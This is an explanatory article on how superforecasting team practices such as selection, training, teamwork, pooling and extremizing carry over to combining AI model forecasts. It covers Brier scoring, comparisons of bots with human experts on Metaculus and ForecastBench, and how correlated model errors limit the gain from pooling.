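# Superforecasting team practices as a template for combining the forecasts of AI models

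## Forecasting tournaments, scores and the Good Judgment Project

In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. The best-known series ran from 2011 to 2015, when a research agency of the US intelligence community paid academic groups to predict leadership changes, armed clashes, oil prices and similar matters. The Good Judgment Project (GJP), led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it. GJP put its most accurate volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, in teams and combined their probabilities by formula. Developers of AI forecasting systems have since borrowed much of this procedure, using models in place of volunteers.

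### From a question to a score

A tournament question must leave little room for dispute about the answer, so it comes with a closing date and a resolution rule, the criteria by which the organisers later decide what happened. On 1 September 2011 GJP's volunteers received a question about whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by 31 December, with "lethal" meaning at least one civilian death. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the best forecasters started near 20%, which was about how often such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods, and went lower as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally in South Korean waters stabbed a coast guard officer to death, and nearly everyone scored badly on the question.

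Forecasters answer with a number because words are ambiguous and because a number can be scored. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success, but they wrote that it had "a fair chance". President Kennedy apparently took this to mean better odds, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) relate in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

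The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* calls such a forecaster a "fence-sitter".

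Under this rule a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting her honest belief. If she believes 70% and says so, she can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to look decisive, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50%. Statisticians call such a rule proper, and not every plausible rule is. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, gives a simple counterexample in which people earn points equal to the probability they placed on the right answer. Asked whether a fair die will show a six, a person who gives the true 17% can then expect 0.72 points, while a person who claims 5% can expect 0.80.

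GJP's papers add the squared errors for both answers, Yes and No, so their scores run from 0 to 2, double the ordinary scale. GJP also scored the forecast standing on each day a question was open and averaged over the days, which rewards people for being right early. Halved to the ordinary scale, the average score on the China Sea question was 0.72 for teams with training and about 0.66 for untrained people working alone. Trained teams did worse on this question even though training and teamwork were the better methods over the whole tournament. Tournaments need dozens or hundreds of questions because a single outcome is very weak evidence of who forecasts well.

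With many questions, one can also check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In 2024, when Metaculus first compared AI systems with expert humans, the systems overestimated how likely events were. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* reports that events to which the AI team gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time.

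Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, 33% of the yes-or-no questions ended in Yes, so a forecaster who answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but useless. The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the forecaster's ability to tell events that will happen from events that will not, plus a term for how variable the outcomes are. For the constant 33% forecast, the first two terms are zero, so the score is the third term, 0.33 × 0.67, or 0.22.

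The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70%, −0.85 at 30% and 4.6 at 99%. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up. If each of two independent reports would move a person from 50% to 70% on its own, together they give log-odds of 1.69, or a probability of 84%. Averaging the two 70% forecasts would still give 70%. Much of the later argument about combining forecasts depends on the difference between these two results, and on how independent the evidence really is.

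Metaculus uses its head-to-head score to compare two forecasters or two teams. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the first gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the second gave it. If an AI system gives an event 60% and a human team gives it 80%, and the event happens, the system scores 100 × ln(0.6/0.8) = −29 against the humans. If the event does not happen, the probabilities are 40% and 20%, and the system scores +69. An average of −10 over many questions means the system typically gave the true outcome about nine-tenths of the probability that the humans gave it. The head-to-head score penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.9 points if the forecaster is right and loses about 230 if the forecaster is wrong.

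### The IARPA tournament

Tetlock had already spent years scoring experts' predictions. In a study published in 2005, he collected some 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists and found that they were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. But he had promised them anonymity, so nobody could publicly win or lose. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) concede in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the study was not designed to bring out anyone's best performance.

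The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament from 2011 to 2015 under a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. The programme aimed to find better techniques to "elicit, weight, and combine the judgments of many intelligence analysts", according to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page. Its premise, according to the US government case study *ACE Forecasting*, was that a group both "informed and diverse" often predicts better than the alternatives.

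Five university-based groups entered. Each recruited its own forecasters and chose how to question them and combine their answers, while IARPA set the questions and scored every group by the same measure. IARPA asked more than 500 questions over four yearly rounds, on topics ranging from the price of Brent crude to who would lead Zimbabwe. GJP alone gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. The comparison between groups covers only the first two rounds, because IARPA stopped funding the rival university groups after the second year, as Luckbox magazine reports in *The Superforecasters*.

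### How GJP ran its experiment

GJP could have tried everything at once and simply hoped to win. Instead it ran experiments inside the tournament, assigning volunteers at random to different conditions. If trained volunteers then forecast better than untrained ones, the training is the likely reason, since chance alone decided who received it. Mellers and colleagues describe the first two years, whose design looked like this:

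| | Year 1 (2011–12) | Year 2 (2012–13) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at the start | 2,246 | 1,648 |
| Questions scored | 85 | 114 |
| Training | None, scenario training or probability training | None or probability training |
| Way of working | Alone; alone but shown others' forecasts; in a team; in a prediction market | Alone; in a team; in a prediction market |
| Elite teams | None | Five teams of 12 |

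In a prediction market, participants trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures and warned them against predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to start from the frequency of similar past events, average available estimates and watch for overconfidence. Each course took about 45 minutes. Team members could use a website to post articles, explain their forecasts and criticise one another's. GJP gave them extra advice on how to do this. Teams had up to 25 members in the first year and up to 15 in the second.

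GJP's volunteers were not representative of the general public. Entry required a university degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests, and nearly two thirds of the volunteers had some postgraduate training. Most were American and 83% were men. GJP paid those who answered at least 25 questions $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters earned a place on a public leaderboard. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, and some might have picked the easy ones, so the researchers compared scores within each question before averaging.

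After the first year, GJP took the five best forecasters from each of its twelve conditions, 60 people or roughly the top 2%, and placed them in elite teams. Their accuracy lasted, although some of the colleagues GJP consulted had expected them to fall back towards the average because they had been lucky in year one. This part of the design is weaker as an experiment because GJP chose the elite members for their scores instead of assigning them at random. Their later success therefore mixes their own ability with whatever they gained from good colleagues, and perhaps from the flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues list among their open questions how well the same people would have done without the title.

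A separate line of work examined how to combine hundreds of individual forecasts into the one probability that GJP sent to IARPA each day. In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues used a panel of more than 2,000 forecasters to compare simple averages of individual forecasts with teams and prediction markets. Teams and markets both did better than the averages. The formula that GJP settled on gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then moved the result away from 50%, a step known as extremizing.

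### What GJP won, and against whom

GJP's best formulas were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues report that GJP's Brier scores, the tournament's official measure, were 60% better than a control group's and 40% better than the other teams'. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, AI Impacts quotes the project's leaders as saying that GJP beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and beat rival universities by between 30% and 70%.

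The 60% margin was measured against the plain average of forecasts from volunteers who had no training and worked alone. This was a respectable baseline, because a crowd's average is already more accurate than most of its members. The margin reflects the combined effect of better people, training, teams and a formula, and doesn't show how much each contributed. A builder who copies only one or two of these elements can't assume they will get the full margin. The evidence also comes from one kind of question. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, nearly all concerned international politics and economics, and every one had a checkable outcome.

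### Language models and forecasting bots

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a question about the future, it can produce some reasoning and a probability. Its training data stop at a certain date, so by itself it lacks the recent news that most tournament questions depend on. A forecasting bot combines the model with an ordinary program that runs searches, passes the results to the model with instructions, repeats the process if needed and submits the answer.

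The simplest bots in regular use are those that Metaculus runs to compare models. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 65 of them, nearly all with the same instructions and each built on a different model or a different way of searching. For each question, the program first collects a summary of the news. It then sends the model about thirty lines of text that cast it as a professional forecaster at a job interview and set out the question, the background, the resolution rule and the date. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one way the answer could turn out to be No and one way it could be Yes. The program asks the model five times and submits a combination of the five answers. The instructions include a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually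 changes slowly, which is close to what GJP taught human volunteers in its scenario training.

Other developers build more elaborate bots. GreeneiBot2, which won that spring tournament, ran several kinds of search in parallel and took screenshots of the web pages that would decide the question. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) attributes the advantage of such systems over a single query to their ability to fetch evidence, use other software and revise a forecast over several steps. It also notes that language models have not proved better than specialised statistical models at extending a series of numbers, so a bot forecasting next month's petrol price may benefit from using one.

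The most relevant systems put the same question to several models. One open-source entry in the spring tournament, nostreambot, queried models from different developers and submitted the median. It included xAI's Grok because Grok's forecasts tended to differ from the others. If three models answer 62%, 70% and 81%, the median is 70%. Averaging their log-odds and converting the result back into a probability gives 72%. A builder might then extremize by multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5, which gives 80%. Extremizing lowers the Brier score from 0.08 to 0.04 if the event happens, and raises it from 0.52 to 0.64 if it does not.

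*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts each combination of model version, instructions and information as a separate forecaster. By that definition, a single model can supply every member of such a group.

Each of GJP's practices has an obvious counterpart in a system of this kind:

- Selection: GJP promoted volunteers on their scores, and a builder can keep the models that have scored best on past questions.
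- Training: a 45-minute course becomes a page of instructions, and a builder can also hand different models different evidence.
- Teamwork: the models can read one another's forecasts and reasons and then revise their own.
- Pooling: a median, an average or a weighted formula turns their answers into one probability.
- Extremizing: a fixed rule then moves that probability away from 50%.

A programmer could build the AI counterparts of all five practices in an afternoon. But the Good Judgment Project applied the original practices to thousands of people who had read different things and made different mistakes, while language models have learned from much the same text.

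## How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

In the live competitions of 2026, the best forecasting bots were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. A year earlier, the bots had been clearly worse.

### Metaculus's Pros against the top ten bots

The closest comparison comes from FutureEval, a series of bot tournaments that Metaculus has run since 2024. In six seasons so far, Pro forecasters have answered some of the same questions as the bots. Pros are paid forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

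In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's batch, and all ten made up the human team. For the bot team, Metaculus took the ten bots that ranked highest on the questions the Pros had not answered. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions.

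Metaculus then pooled each team's forecasts in the same way, taking the median probability for yes-or-no questions and averaging the members' probability distributions for numerical ones. The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
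| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6, as implied by p = 0.935 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the probability that the bot team gave the true outcome was typically about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. Metaculus estimated the chance of so large a human lead arising by luck at about 1 in 100,000. By spring 2026, the figure had risen to about 99%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest score. Neither the spring nor the summer score differs significantly from zero, and the change between them is well within chance (p = 0.784). These results do not establish a tie, because with about 100 questions a season, the summer result is compatible with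 a lead of several points for either side.

In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. The bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on numerical ones, where it had scored −23.2 a year earlier. These subsets are too small to support firm conclusions. Bots can also have an advantage on numerical questions that is unrelated to foresight, because they submit forecasts by program and can put all their probability on whole numbers, while humans have to shape a curve on a screen. When Metaculus notices this advantage on a question where only whole numbers are possible, it converts the question to a format that removes it.

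Individual Pros still outrank individual bots. Metaculus ranks individuals by total peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster did on each question than everyone else who answered it. In spring, Pros took the first nine places. GreeneiBot2, the winner of the bot tournament, came tenth, and another bot, Preseen-Atlas, came eleventh, just ahead of the last Pro. The best Pro averaged 25.3 points a question and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5. Because the ranking uses total points, a bot ranks lower when it fails to submit forecasts. Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came fifteenth, although its average of 23.2 would have placed it fifth. In summer, Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten.

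The two sides worked under quite different conditions:

- Time: Pros had three days for each question. Bots had 90 minutes, at the end of the same three days, so they could at least search the latest news.
- Contact: Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots worked apart, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them.
- Selection: Metaculus chose the Pros on their past records. It chose the bots, out of a much larger field, on their results in the same season.

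So only the human team had anything like the teamwork of GJP's volunteers. This may also explain why the two teams scored about the same although the Pros were better individually. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, and pooling ten bots closed most of that gap. Pooling probably added less to the Pros, because they had already read one another's forecasts before Metaculus took the median. Nobody has tested this explanation. Pooling also helps only if the members are good, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

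Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, has a commercial interest in how its Pro forecasters perform because it sells their services, as well as tournaments and private forecasting sites.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that studies forecasting methods, runs a continuous test called ForecastBench. Tetlock is one of the authors of the paper that introduced it, and a grant from the funder Open Philanthropy pays for its upkeep. Each round has 500 questions, half of each kind:

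- Dataset questions: a program generates these from regularly updated sources, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict.
- Market questions: FRI takes these from sites where people already trade or forecast on the event, including Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. Forecasters see the probability that the site showed ten days before their answers are due.

When FRI first compared superforecasters with language models, in 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat the best model. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) cites two guesses from a podcast about how long models would need to catch up: the statistician Nate Silver expected 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In early 2026 the superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*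 (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) estimates that this gap equals about a year of progress and projects parity for November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of the superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall on 6 July, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, which has its own entry on the benchmark. But if the superforecasters and Cassi's system were equally accurate, the superforecasters would still lead by at least this much about 41% of the time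 by chance. The figure for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries was about 15%.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median, which no named AI system had done before. FRI considers market questions the better test of judgment because many concern one-off events. Dataset questions suit language models, which can look up a long series of figures and work out a base rate far faster than a person can. In a provisional ranking that uses only dataset questions, 17 AI entries placed ahead of the superforecasters.

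Several of the leading entries already combine forecasts. An earlier version of Cassi's system used two OpenAI models and had another model review their reasoning. Torchcast combines commercial models with ones it trained itself, and xAI averaged eight answers from a single model.

The human and AI forecasters in this comparison never answered the same questions. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of FRI's public data and code, 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, which may have been easier or harder. FRI therefore adjusts each score for difficulty, and on market questions it does so by subtracting the market's squared error.

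On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220. Cassi's lead is therefore less than 0.005, and it depends on the assumption that beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in both periods. Dominus found that this is not true in general, because forecasters gain most on the market when the market's forecast is uncertain. With the mix of questions in 2024, however, correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

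### Good Judgment's objections

The company Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputed the claim within days. In *Not So Fast*, it first objects that FRI compared steadily improving AI systems with human performance from 2024. FRI had listed this among its caveats, adding that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It had also warned that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results are more consistent with AI matching the humans than with AI beating them.

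Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. FRI pooled their answers by taking the median, but the forecasters did not work in teams, and in GJP's experiments teams beat individuals. A superforecaster team would therefore probably do better on ForecastBench than these forecasters did.

FutureEval's results partly answer this objection, because its Pros could discuss every question and still had no clear lead in 2026. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus in support of the objection, noting that the Pros had led every season "by a large margin". That was true of the results available in July, before Wilson (2026) released the spring figures on 2 September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

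FRI's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment also argues that such questions are really dataset questions, and that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. FRI's benchmark contains too few questions about such situations to show who is better at forecasting them.

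#### Copying the market

The most serious criticism is that AI systems may be following the market prices they see. FRI reported that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Cassi's entry includes a step in which a model reviews any forecast that differs greatly from the market's and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved the system's score by nearly 0.01 Brier points, which is twice its later lead over the superforecasters.

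Dominus tested the charge by calculating what a forecaster would score by submitting the displayed price unchanged. FRI publishes its results as an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would score 70.9. FRI's own plain models scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 after seeing it, so copying it exactly would have given them a higher score. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market.

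Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Copying the displayed market price can't explain a score that high, and copying a fresh price on the day the forecasts were due would have earned only about 72.3. However, improving on a market price is much easier than forecasting without one. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right".

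It isn't certain that either Cassi or the superforecasters can beat the market. With 527 entries, a couple will look better than the market by luck, and after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, no entry had a demonstrable edge. Respondents to an FRI survey had raised the same worry about ForecastBench, where new AI entries arrive every two weeks. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who expected that some system would eventually pass the human mark "by chance". Dominus argues that it is fair to test Cassi and the superforecasters without the correction because others had singled them out before the analysis began, and in those tests both beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

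Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did only as well as the market, and its written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters kept their forecast at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.006 when the answer is Yes, and a single wrong forecast of 100% receives an infinite penalty under a logarithmic score.

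Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the company's superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices on the day before the election. The superforecasters were more confident than the market in the Democrats who won in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. Races on the same night share a national swing, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests. The comparison also didn't include any AI systems.

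FRI promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, but had published no results from it by early December. Good Judgment doubts that another one-off round would settle much. It wants a standing competition in which both sides update their forecasts and decision-makers propose the questions.

### The Metaculus Cups

Bots and people also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest held each season with about 50 or 60 questions. In summer 2025, a bot from the AI company Mantic finished eighth of 549, the first bot to reach the top ten. Ben Wilson, the Metaculus engineer who runs its comparisons of bots with humans, cautioned that the contest had few questions and that most contestants were amateurs (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025).

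In the spring 2026 Cup, humans came first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this a statistical dead heat, given how much luck such a contest involves. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, the bot laertes was first with 661 points, a human was second with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares these contests to exhibition matches. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind.

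De Neufville's explanation is that bots can do research that people skip. People often rely on intuition because looking everything up would take them a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

A high rank in the Cup can overstate a forecaster's skill, because most people who enter answer only a few questions and so collect few points. In spring 2026, a simple bot entered by Metaculus finished 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 contestants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research, gives similar figures for earlier Cups: 37th of 51 regular participants in summer 2025 and 23rd of 42 that autumn.

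### What the strongest bots are made of

The gap between simple and elaborate bots has widened. One of Metaculus's simple bots won the FutureEval tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the following quarter. In spring 2026 the best of them came 18th of 173. A builder who sends a question to an ordinary model with a page of instructions should no longer expect to match the accuracy of the top ten bots. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

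All these results concern traditional questions, which ask whether something will happen by a certain date. About a year before Alexander wrote, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a given party won an election. The systems did significantly worse, and the experts Alexander consulted thought they were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. AI systems are also weak at forecasting progress in AI, and human forecasters have made the same mistake. In summer 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, but AI had solved one by November.

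The bots also have a good deal in common. Of the outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey after the spring tournament, the ten with the best results all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model for their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

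## Measuring how independent the models are

Pooling works because some forecasts on a question are too high and others are too low, so averaging them cancels part of the error. Pooling does little when all the forecasts err in the same direction. Many of the leading bots rely on the same few OpenAI models, so a pool of these bots may contain much less independent judgment than its size suggests.

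### What correlation costs

Suppose k forecasters answer the same questions. A forecaster's error on a question is the stated probability minus the outcome. Assume that the errors average zero, that every forecaster's errors have the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ², and taking an average divides the total by k²:

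variance of the average error = (kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²) / k² = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Because the errors average zero, σ² is also each forecaster's expected Brier score, and the formula gives the expected Brier score of the pool. A group of n fully independent forecasters would bring it down to σ²/n. The actual group is therefore worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent forecasters. This is the effective number of forecasters. The statistician Leslie Kish used the same formula in survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood or household tend to give similar answers.

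| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

However many forecasters are combined, they count as at most 1/r independent ones, where r is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters count as about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 1.3. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 count as more than any number with a correlation of 0.5.

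The formula leaves out bias. If every member overestimates by ten percentage points on average, the pool does too, and this adds 0.01 to its Brier score no matter how many members it has.

### The spread of the forecasts

The gain from pooling also follows from an exact identity, which *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. The Brier score of the average forecast equals the average Brier score of the individual forecasts minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from the average forecast. The table applies this identity to three groups of three forecasters, in each case for an event that happened.

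| Forecasts | Members' average score | Spread | Pool's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 70%, 90% | 0.117 | 0.027 | 0.090 |
| 40%, 70%, 100% | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| 10%, 50%, 70% | 0.383 | 0.062 | 0.321 |

Since the spread can't be negative, the pool never scores worse than its average member. Extra spread helps only if the members stay about as accurate as before, because changing the forecasts changes both terms. The second group has more than twice the spread of the first but the same pooled score, because its members' average score is worse by the same amount as the increase in spread. The third group has the largest spread and by far the worst pooled score.

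The identity also compares the pool with its average member, not its best one. In the first group, the forecaster who said 90% scored 0.01, which was better than the pool. The identity holds exactly only for averages, so a builder who takes the median, as Metaculus does for yes-or-no questions, gets no such guarantee.

The two formulas agree. When the members are equally accurate and unbiased, the expected spread is σ²(1 − r)(1 − 1/k), so a lower error correlation means a larger spread.

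### A correlation of 0.77

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how correlated the errors of three language models were on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, and each had at least 20 human forecasters. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of each question and asked for only a probability, without searches or written reasoning. All three models are now several generations old.

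The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlations for the other two pairs were 0.75 and 0.74, for a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective number at about 1.3. However, the formula gives 1.18 for three models, and 1.3 is the limit it approaches as more equally correlated models are added. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

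Some of the outcomes were probably in the models' training data. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78, so this leakage doesn't explain the result.

A more serious problem with the measure is that each error contains the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Two people who know nothing about a set of questions, half of which resolve Yes, might each answer 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each person's errors, and the noise contributes 0.01. Only the outcome is common to both, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. This is higher than the correlation between GPT-4o and Claude, even though the two people share no information or habits of thought.

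The 0.96 correlation correctly indicates how little pooling would help. Pooling the two people, or a thousand like them, could lower the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25 at most, as the formula for the effective number predicts. But pooling adds so little because nobody in the group could foresee the outcomes, so a high correlation of this kind doesn't show that the forecasters think alike, only that pooling will add little on these questions.

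Spiro writes that the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, and that the correlation between the models' errors is three to five times as high. This comparison holds only if the human figures come from the same calculation on similar questions, and Spiro did not compute the correlation for the Metaculus forecasters.

Spiro's own numbers allow a rough correction. On the questions without likely leakage, the Metaculus community's forecast had a Brier score of 0.100 and the three models averaged 0.234. If nobody could have avoided the community's error, that error alone would make the errors of two models correlate at 0.100/0.234, or 0.43. To reach the observed 0.78, the rest of their errors would have to correlate at about 0.6. By the same reasoning, the errors of two people who each scored 0.150 and shared only the unavoidable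 error would correlate at 0.67, far above the range that Spiro quotes for humans. So the models do seem to share a good deal of avoidable error, but the difference between models and people is probably much smaller than the figures of 0.77 for models and 0.1 to 0.3 for people suggest.

#### Agreement at the World Cup

Agreement between forecasters raises the same problem. *WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on predicting each of the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off. The models could search the web, and each received the same file on both teams. They agreed on the result (win, draw or loss) in 76.0% of matches but were right in only 63.9% on average. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Guo, 2026) found that four models had the same first choice in 92% of matches.

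Wang and colleagues call this herding, but ideal forecasters would also agree more often than they were right. If the favourite is the most likely winner of every match and wins 64% of the time, six ideal forecasters will all pick the favourite every time and be wrong in 36% of matches. The models did pick the bookmaker's favourite in 86% to 90% of matches. Each model predicted only 8 to 14 draws when 27 occurred, but this is also weak evidence of a shared bias, because a draw can be fairly likely in many matches without being the most likely result in any of them.

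A majority vote among such models added little in the tournament. It was right in 65.4% of matches, only one match more than the bookmaker's favourite, which was right in 64.4%. In Guo's test, which scored probabilities, none of the four models beat the market's Brier score. The share of forecasts that mentioned the market ranged from 12% for one model to 100% for another, so models can make the same pick while citing quite different evidence.

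### Fairer tests

A fair comparison gives people and models the same questions and treats their errors the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes close, although the task was reading rather than forecasting. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of short texts. In two of the three datasets, they judged whether the second text followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more likely of two explanations. A hundred people had already judged each item, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

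The nine models' errors had correlations of 0.33 to 0.39, so together the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent voters. Kohli estimated that ten human answers to the same items were worth 4.0 to 5.8, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. On this test, the models' errors were two to five times as correlated as people's.

Two features of the method favour the humans. Kohli drew each human answer at random from the pooled answers to that item, which removes any consistent individual habits. And because the right answer was defined as the one most people gave, a mistake that most people made counted as correct. A panel of ten real people, scored against a separate answer key, might have looked less independent.

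#### Taking out difficulty

Forecasters may also err together just because some questions are hard. Kohli tested this by grouping the items by how much human annotators had disagreed about them, then shuffling each model's errors within each group. If difficulty alone made the models fail together, the shuffled errors would still be about as correlated as the real ones. In the main dataset, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of it. An item can still be easy for people but hard for every model, and the shuffle doesn't separate errors on such items from other shared mistakes.

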